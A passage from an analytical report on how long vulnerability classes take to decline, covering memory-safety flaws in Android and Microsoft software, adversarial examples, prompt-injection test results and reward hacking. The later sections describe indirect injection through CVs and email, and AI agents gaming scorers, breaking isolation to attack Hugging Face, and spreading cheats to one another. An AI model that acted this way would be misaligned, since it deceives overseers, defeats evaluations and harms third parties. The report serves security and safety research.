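| Stack overflows, number at Microsoft | Fell sharply in 2011 and stayed low | About 23 years | About 15 years |
| Stack overflows, attacks on Microsoft software | None seen in 2014 | About 26 years | About 18 years |
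| All memory corruption, share at Microsoft | Still about 70% in 2019 | At least 31 years, unfinished | At least 23 years, unfinished |
| All memory corruption, use in attacks | Almost a third of KEV entries in the 2025 Top 25 | At least 36 years, unfinished | At least 28 years, unfinished |

Counting from Anderson's report instead of from 1988 makes the intervals 16 years longer. The number of use-after-free flaws at Microsoft fell about nine years after 2007, the starting point for that class. Their use in attacks has still not declined after at least 18 years.

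## Memory-safety flaws in Android

In 2019, memory-safety flaws still made up about 70% of all vulnerabilities at Microsoft and 76% in Android, Google's phone operating system. Android's share fell to 24% by 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The whole class declined, not just one subclass such as stack overflows. This took about six years from when Google made preventing these flaws a priority, and came 37 years after the Morris worm.

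### New code in safe languages

Memory-safety flaws had been the largest source of Android vulnerabilities since the system's first release, according to Android Open Source Project documentation. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. Much of Android was already written in Java, which is memory-safe but unsuitable for the lowest levels of an operating system. Android 12, released in 2021, added support for Rust, which can replace C and C++ at those levels.

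Google focused on writing new components in memory-safe languages rather than rewriting its old code. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024) argues that this is enough if the new components work smoothly with the existing C++. The change was gradual. Google (2022) reported that Android 13 was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe, and Rust still made up only about 21% of the new code in C, C++ and Rust. Google's own programmers first added more Rust than C++ in 2025.

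The number of memory flaws in Android had fallen greatly by 2024, even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation depends on the age of the code.

### Why flaws thin out as code ages

Programmers add flaws when they write or change code, and people then gradually find and fix them. If people find the same fraction of the remaining flaws every year, the number left falls exponentially:

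flaws left after t years = flaws at the start × e^(−t ÷ L)

Here e is about 2.718 and L is the average lifetime of a flaw, from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Google uses 2.5 years for L, based on Android and Chromium, the open-source code behind the Chrome browser. After five years the exponent is −2, so the code has about 14% as many flaws per line as when it was new.

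Suppose programmers add 100 memory flaws a year and people find 100 a year. With L at 2.5 years, the code contains 250 undiscovered flaws at any time. If programmers switch half of their new work to a safe language, they add only 50 a year. The number found falls to 68 a year after two and a half years and to 57 after five, even though nobody has rewritten old code and the amount of unsafe code is still growing.

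Google ran a more realistic simulation, in which the codebase doubled every six years. Over ten years, developers switched to memory-safe languages for new code, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. By the final year, the simulated codebase had more unsafe code than at the start but considerably fewer memory-safety flaws.

The best independent evidence on lifetimes comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022). They collected 5,914 CVE records from 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, and used the history of the lines changed by each fix to estimate when programmers had introduced the flaw. They checked this method against 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already traced. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the data. The average lifetime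 was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. With that value for L, five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, so the effect is real but weaker than in Google's own data.

On the study's fitted curve, 78% of flaws were more than a year old when they were fixed. Google therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as confirming that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. New code has more flaws per line, but a large old codebase can still contain most of the flaws.

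Flaw lifetimes also vary between projects, from about two years in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. If programmers completely stopped adding flaws, the number found each year would still take about five years to halve in OpenSSL and less than a year and a half in Chromium.

### The figures since 2019

Google counts the memory flaws in its Android security bulletins, which list vulnerabilities it rates as critical or high in severity.

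| Year | Memory flaws | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 27 by September, 36 projected for the year | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Below 20% |

The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 memory-safety flaws in Android for 2024. If we use 50 to be cautious, the yearly-change formula gives a fall of 26% a year from 2019, so the number halved about every 2.3 years. With Google's projection of 36, the number fell 31% a year and halved every 1.9 years. The count rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually large number of reports that year.

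The early part of the decline probably wasn't due to researchers losing interest in Android. The bulletins listed around 20 vulnerabilities a month from 2019 to 2022, and Google's percentages imply that flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 a year to about 150. Researchers were still finding many flaws, although some may have switched from memory flaws to easier targets. A loss of interest is harder to rule out for later years, because the implied total for 2024 is only about 150, compared with nearly 240 in 2022.

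The flaws that disappeared were mostly serious ones. In 2022 memory flaws made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. They also accounted for 78% of the Android flaws that Google had confirmed in real attacks over the previous few years. Google gives no yearly figures for attacks, so we can't tell whether attacks using memory flaws declined at the same rate.

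### Rust compared with C and C++

By 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the historical rate for Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines and describes the difference as more than a thousandfold.

Dividing the two figures gives a ratio of 5,000, but an estimate based on one flaw is very rough. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single observed event extends to about 5.6 events, which would lower the ratio to about 900. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if nine out of ten were still undiscovered, Rust would have 500 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line, so it clearly prevents nearly all of them.

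The one exception, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. Google found it before the code reached a public release. It would not have been exploitable on most devices, because Android's standard memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with areas the program cannot access. Writing past the end of a block therefore crashes the program instead of corrupting other data. Some manufacturers' phones don't use Scudo, and Google is trying to make it mandatory.

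About 4% of Android's Rust is in sections where programmers have relaxed some of the language's checks. If those 200,000 lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory flaws. Google suggests several reasons why they don't, including that reviewers give them extra attention and that most of Rust's checks still apply.

Rust also seems to have made Android's programmers more productive. They undid medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review. The comparison used changes of similar size by largely overlapping groups of programmers, but some of the difference may come from the kinds of task they chose to do in Rust. If Rust caused most of the difference, that helps explain why developers adopted it faster than the earlier defences that slowed programs down.

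### Did the languages cause the decline?

During the same years, Google also introduced Scudo and several tools that detect memory errors on phones in use, and it expanded its fuzzing of old code. Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation doesn't prove causation, but argued that these measures couldn't explain such a large shift, because other projects had adopted them without seeing a similar shift.

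Judging by Google's own model, something besides the change of language may also have reduced Android's memory flaws. If Android's programmers had added no memory flaws after 2019, and flaws had an average lifetime of 2.5 years, the number found would have fallen by 33% a year, from 223 in 2019 to about 30 in 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024, which is surprisingly close given that the team was still writing a lot of new C++. Another possible explanation for the low number is that people were finding flaws faster than in the model. Google noted that the results were better than in its simulation and suggested that its work on the existing C and C++ might be the reason.

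The measurements also come from Google, whose strategy they support. Google rates the severity of each flaw, and the count includes only serious ones. If a mitigation makes a certain kind of overflow harmless, Google may rate it lower and leave it out, so the count would fall even if programmers made just as many mistakes. This probably had some effect, but it's unlikely to explain a drop of more than 80%. Rust code has a much lower density of flaws, which suggests that prevention was the main cause of the lasting decline, though the other defences probably made it faster.

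It is harder to say how far the result applies outside Google. The company chooses the languages its Android programmers use, trains them, and can pay for tools that connect old code to new. In 2024 it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for work on connecting Rust with C++. Nobody has similar control over the programmers who write thousands of independent C libraries. Many of them maintain old programs and write little new code, so a rule about new code would not change much. Google also started with an advantage because the parts of Android that apps can reach directly were mostly in Java.

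### Old flaws and the 2026 figures

Flaws become rarer with age only because people find them. Lifetime studies leave out the flaws nobody has found yet, so their averages are too low. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws fixed each year was rising by about 43 days a year. They thought the more likely explanation was that the code was getting older while programmers added flaws at least as fast as people fixed them. The average could also have risen if people were fixing flaws faster than programmers added them, leaving mostly old ones, but the shape of the age distribution hadn't changed in the way this would require.

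AI tools are now finding some of the oldest memory-safety flaws. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) is by a programmer who added networking code to the operating system OpenBSD in 1998. The code contained a mistake that could crash the machine. OpenBSD's developers review its code unusually carefully, but nobody noticed the mistake until Anthropic's AI system Mythos found it in April 2026, 27 years later. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports a similar discovery with another Anthropic tool.

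These cases don't refute the lifetime argument. If the study's exponential curve held for 27 years, about one flaw in 700 would survive that long, and large projects have had thousands of flaws, so a few such survivors would be expected. But the curve is unreliable beyond about 14 years, so old code may hold more flaws than the curve predicts. A single version of Firefox included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, according to LWN's *Firefox*.

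Memory-safety flaws are still being found in Android. *Xint Code Discovers Three High Sev Bugs in Android* (Leano, 2026) describes a flaw in the C++ Bluetooth code that let an attacker corrupt the heap without any action by the user. Google fixed it in June 2026.

Google fixed 216 Android flaws of all kinds in November 2026 (Abdullahi, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*, 2026), up from 25 in October (窓の杜, *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性*, 2026). These totals may not be comparable with the earlier average of 20 a month, since Android's security bulletins also list flaws in chipmakers' components. Google does not appear to have published what share of the 2026 flaws were memory-safety flaws, so we don't know whether the decline has continued.

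Even a rise in that share might only reflect AI searches of old code. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* reports that memory corruption accounts for 50.1% of the flaw-class labels on vulnerabilities that AI found, compared with 18.4% across all 2026 records.

### When to start the clock

| Starting point | Year | Time until memory flaws fell below 20% of Android's total, in 2025 |
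|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | 37 years |
| Android's first release | 2008 | 17 years |
| First stable version of Rust | 2015 | 10 years |
| Google's move to memory-safe languages | About 2019 | About 6 years |

The time from the start of a programme measures how quickly one organisation can reduce a class of flaw once it has a remedy and decides to adopt it. The time from identification also includes the years when nobody had a suitable remedy or made a serious effort to use one. For Android's low-level code, a programme like Google's could hardly have begun before Rust was ready.

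The shorter interval is also biased towards success, because we judge Google's programme to have been serious partly by the fact that it worked. Microsoft's long effort against memory flaws was serious too, and an interval measured from its start would still have been unfinished in 2019. Google's programme probably succeeded sooner because it stopped programmers from adding most new memory flaws, while Microsoft's relied on catching mistakes and making them harder to exploit.

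Six years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a flaw class takes to decline in an organisation that controls its own code, has a remedy that removes the whole class, and applies it to most new work. A forecast that starts from the discovery of a flaw must also include the wait before such a programme begins, which was about 31 years for memory corruption.

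## Adversarial examples and prompt injection

Google could start reducing Android's memory flaws because suitable memory-safe languages already existed. Nobody has found an equivalent for two flaw classes in AI systems, adversarial examples and prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an AI model gets it wrong. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model was only supposed to read. Researchers described adversarial examples in December 2013, and prompt injection got its name in September 2022, but neither flaw class has declined yet.

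### A cat classified as guacamole

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, the paper that described adversarial examples, showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier give almost any wrong answer. In an example from Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat as a tabby cat, with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labels the photograph guacamole, with 99% confidence.

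Finding such a change takes no special insight. To train a classifier, developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. An attacker does the same calculation but leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture:

```
training:  change the weights so that loss(weights, picture, "cat") falls
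attack:    change the picture so that loss(weights, picture, "cat") rises
```

The test limits how much the attacker may change the picture, so that it stays recognisable. In the most common version, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Anyone who can train a model can use the same method to attack it, so defences should be easy to check. Carlini, a computer security researcher, says he can tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works. Ordinary programs have no such shortcut, and people had to look for their flaws one at a time.

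### More than 9,000 papers

Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, by Carlini's count, and his own papers repeatedly showed that published defences failed. In the talk he breaks a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right. When he ran the paper's own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. The paper offered an explanation, but an attack that makes a classifier more accurate is probably pushing in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

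Carlini also looks at the record scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, because a bad paper at a good conference doesn't show what the best defences can do. In 2020 researchers introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and used it to recheck earlier defences. The best accuracy under attack had been rising in roughly a straight line, which made Carlini fairly optimistic. Extending the line would have given about 90% by the time of his talk, some four years later, but progress flattened.

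Progress had not resumed by July 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard for this test and found that the best model classified 75.28% of the pictures correctly under attack. An ordinary classifier scores close to zero under the same conditions, so the defences help, but the best still fails on about one picture in four. All 98 models on the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024. The lack of newer entries fits Carlini's plateau, though researchers may also have lost interest in the test, much as they may have stopped looking for symbolic-link flaws in the 2000s.

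The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the pictures a model learns from. It makes the model worse at classifying unaltered pictures. The leaderboard's best model gets 6.4% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of accuracy of 7.6 percentage points. This loss could discourage developers from using the defence, just as slower programs discouraged them from using some memory defences.

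Carlini suggests that researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the model and can alter any pixel. Few real attackers have that much access, and nobody gains anything by making a model label a cat as guacamole. A defence against weaker attackers might be easier to find. But the original problem still has no known remedy for the whole class 13 years after it was first described, and all of that time counts as fix lag.

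### Instructions hidden in a document

Language models have a related weakness. A program built on one usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the model needs into a single text, called a prompt. Suppose a company uses such a program to judge whether job applicants meet its requirements. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, in text too faint for people to notice, and the model might follow it instead of judging the CV. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the applicant never uses the program. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the instruction into the program.

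The damage depends on what the application can do. A model that only writes summaries might produce a misleading one. An agent, an AI system that takes actions for its user, might forward the user's private messages to a stranger after reading a malicious email. The attacker can send the same email to thousands of people without knowing which of them use such an agent. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw reported in 2025 in Microsoft's assistant 365 Copilot, could let an attacker extract data without the victim doing anything.

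Simon Willison, co-creator of Django, used the name "prompt injection" in a blog post on 12 September 2022. People had already reported the problem as a form of command execution, so counting from that date makes the interval slightly too short.

### No boundary between code and data

Willison's term "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, and in both flaws a system treats data as an instruction. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison was dangerous, arguing that it leads developers to expect a complete fix.

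Parameterized queries work because a database can receive commands and values separately. A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and the attacker's text go through the same calculation.

Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or use a second system to look for suspicious text. David C describes all these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever completely prevent prompt injection.

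His argument applies to the way language models work now. It doesn't rule out a model learning to tell instructions from data almost perfectly, and the success rates from 2026 suggest that some models have become much better at it. But a learned distinction isn't guaranteed to hold for text unlike anything in the model's training.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, Hardy's name for a program that mixes up authority from two sources. Programmers could repair the compiler in Hardy's example by keeping the two sources apart. A language model can't reliably separate them, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the possible damage with ordinary code. Under one simple rule, a model reading somebody's text has only that person's rights. An agent would then have no access to private files while reading a stranger's email, and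 no wording in the email could change that.

Such a rule can make a particular application safe, but it also makes an agent much less useful, since many people want one that can read their email and act on it. The rule only mitigates the problem, because the model still can't identify whose instructions it should follow.

David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built SQL into many websites without protecting them, and a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. He says the flaw is now rare in websites, which matches OWASP's test data but not the CVE records. Unlike those website developers, developers of AI applications do not yet have a remedy they can adopt.

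### Success rates against fixed attacks

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack had a 4.7% chance of success against Anthropic's Opus 4.5. With ten attempts the chance was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

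If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.5 this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because the model resists some attacks far more reliably than others, so repeating those attacks adds little. Repeated attempts can still raise a low success rate to a high one.

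Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which it developed with the British and American government institutes for testing AI and with model developers, contains 37 scenarios. In each one, a successful injection would do serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment. Gray Swan collected attacks from its public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, gives these success rates for three of its models:

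| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks designed for those models would put them at a disadvantage.

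These rates can change even when the model stays the same. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts in an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the rate was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained new scenarios and 670 new attacks and Anthropic had changed part of the set-up.

The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September test used 110 scenarios and allowed ten attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with "auto mode", which checks incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. But testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios,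 at 95% confidence.

### Attackers that improve

Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios in which an AI agent writes code, then gives it 200 attempts at each. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The probes in the last column are the safeguard that checks incoming material.

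| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked well protected when tested with the earlier attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Even with the probes switched on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

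When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic's filters pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes in the Fable 5.1 figures came through Opus 4.8, and the attacker failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the filters may have removed the most dangerous requests first, leaving Fable 5.1 with an easier sample. The same attacker did succeed directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5.

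Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Shade practises on the scenarios it is later tested on. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts may attract attention. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often real attacks succeed, but they are better evidence that nearly every scenario still has successful attacks that a fixed benchmark could easily miss.

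Tests of agents that control a computer through its screen show clearer progress. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers had beaten an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. Anthropic's September test also had 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and Shade beat Fable 5.1 in 2 of them. If the scenarios were the same, the number an attacker could break fell from 11 to 2 in seven months.

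OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built and trains at the same time as a group of defending models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, gets a reward when an injection works, and the defenders get one for resisting it and finishing their original task. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent running a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

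OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time on the newer model. OpenAI found no loss in the model's other abilities, so it doesn't seem to have become safer just by refusing more requests. But the 0.05% measures resistance to attack methods the model was trained on. The results for Opus 5 show how much worse a model can do against new methods.

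Indirect injections, which an agent encounters when it reads email or web pages, remain harder to stop than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a later model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one in 35 indirect injections therefore succeeded.

Newer models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. An analysis from the Norwegian research institute Simula found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8, with an attack success rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5%. Whether a model has improved can depend on the test and on which earlier model it is compared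 with.

### Fewer successes, but no remedy

For image classifiers, an attacker can follow the loss directly and usually finds an adversarial example if there is one nearby. This is harder with text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Carlini said this might make language models easier to defend, since text offers an attacker far fewer possibilities than a picture, but he was more concerned that nobody knew how to check such a defence. Shade and GPT-Red have since made these checks much more demanding, but a better attacker may still find an attack that they miss.

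OpenAI does not seem to expect a complete solution soon. According to The Decoder, it said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. In its July 2026 article on GPT-Red, OpenAI is more optimistic about making models robust, but it also reports that training the attacker further kept revealing new threats to existing models. Anthropic says in its September card that it will keep strengthening its safeguards, but it does not predict an end to the problem.

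Even a low success rate leaves the flaw in place. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% for a single attempt, an attacker who tried a different benchmark attack on each of 1,000 agents would expect about one success, and could then reuse the successful text against other agents built on the same model. A parameterized query, by contrast, prevents injection through any text a user enters as a value. Developers are also connecting language models to more applications, so the number of successful attacks could rise even as the success rate falls.

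By December 2026, prompt injection had gone four years and three months without a known remedy for the whole class. Its fix lag is therefore at least that long, compared with at least 13 years for adversarial examples. Prompt injection may decline in practice before anyone finds such a remedy. For the best-protected models, that decline may already have begun, since attackers now fail far more often in several tests than they did a year earlier. None of these tests counts successful attacks on real users, so they can't show whether prompt injection has declined outside the laboratory.

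## Reward hacking and sycophancy

Unlike adversarial examples and prompt injection, reward hacking and sycophancy can appear without an attacker. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on the measure its developers use for training or testing without serving the measure's purpose. In sycophancy, it tells users what they want to hear. Researchers described reward hacking as a general problem in 2016 and first measured sycophancy systematically in 2022. They have published many figures on both since then, but those from different years are rarely comparable.

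### A boat that never finished the race

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The designer must turn a goal into that number, and people noticed early that this could go wrong. A well-known textbook describes a vacuum cleaner that ejects its collected dust so that it can collect more. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, mentions an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

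"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June 2016) listed reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. June 2016 is the best identification date because earlier accounts each described a single system.

The standard example came six months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats but earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

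This particular mistake already had a remedy. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets were a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards the goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means that the designer gives each position a value and rewards only changes in it. In the simplest version:

reward for a move = value of the new position − value of the old position

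If a boat earns reward for moving toward the finish and loses the same amount for moving away, going round in a circle earns nothing. Researchers proved in 1999 that adding rewards of this kind doesn't change which strategy is best. But the method still needs a correct score for the final result, which is easy to define for a race and much harder for a request such as "write a good program".

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, from human feedback or from many similar games. Human feedback later became a standard way to train chatbots, but it gave systems a new score to exploit, the judge's approval. In one early case, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought the claw had grabbed it.

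### Cheating on programming tasks

By 2025, language models were reward hacking while writing software. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program instead found the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

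METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST task set. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, or at least 30% of runs, and it happened in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggested that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could see the full scoring code. Instructions hardly helped. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs, both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat". When o3 was asked to use only methods the designer had likely intended, the rate was 95%, but with 20 runs per instruction the increase could be chance.

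A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Other tests do not show a steady increase. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five models it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relation between cheating and capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also found that studies disagree. In two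 studies, more capable models generally cheated more, though one company's models were an exception in each. In a third, more capable models cheated less.

Anthropic's figures show a decline in cheating between two of its own models. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, gives the rate of cheating on impossible programming problems as 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. Both models faced the same test, so this is better evidence of improvement than a comparison across reports, but it covers only two models.

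### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, reward hacking by OpenAI's agents led to an attack on another company. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

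Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they didn't need the attack to find the answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade.

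This conclusion depends on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may be incomplete. Because the transcripts were very long and numbered about 1,300, METR had AI tools do much of the reading, and it describes those tools as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common stated reason for joining. Some agents sought login credentials or solutions to specific tasks. An unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 5%, so the incident is weak evidence of how often released models behave this way.

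OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better in the company's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra's cheating rate was 0.0% in a test with hard problems that resembled the conditions behind the July attack. But Greenblatt compared the result to "whack-a-mole", in which developers suppress specific behaviours without changing what causes them.

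AISI's results support his doubts. In a simulation of that summer's incidents, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to get it accepted. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have acted differently in a real one. The same uncertainty applies to its good results. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, said low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised tests.

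### How one cheat spreads

Most evaluations examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to write special code to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

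When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same OpenAI model into teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example was only part of the cause. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent's work. In another experiment, the cheating rate was 44% when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. So telling agents how acceptance worked may account for a large part of the difference between 7% and 94%.

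Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, perhaps because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after.

The effect also had limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. That difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All the experiments used programming problems with a single faulty test, so results may differ for other kinds of work.

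### Remedies for reward hacking

Developers can fix a loophole in a scoring program when they find it, but each fix removes only that loophole, as a patch removes one bug. When Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands.

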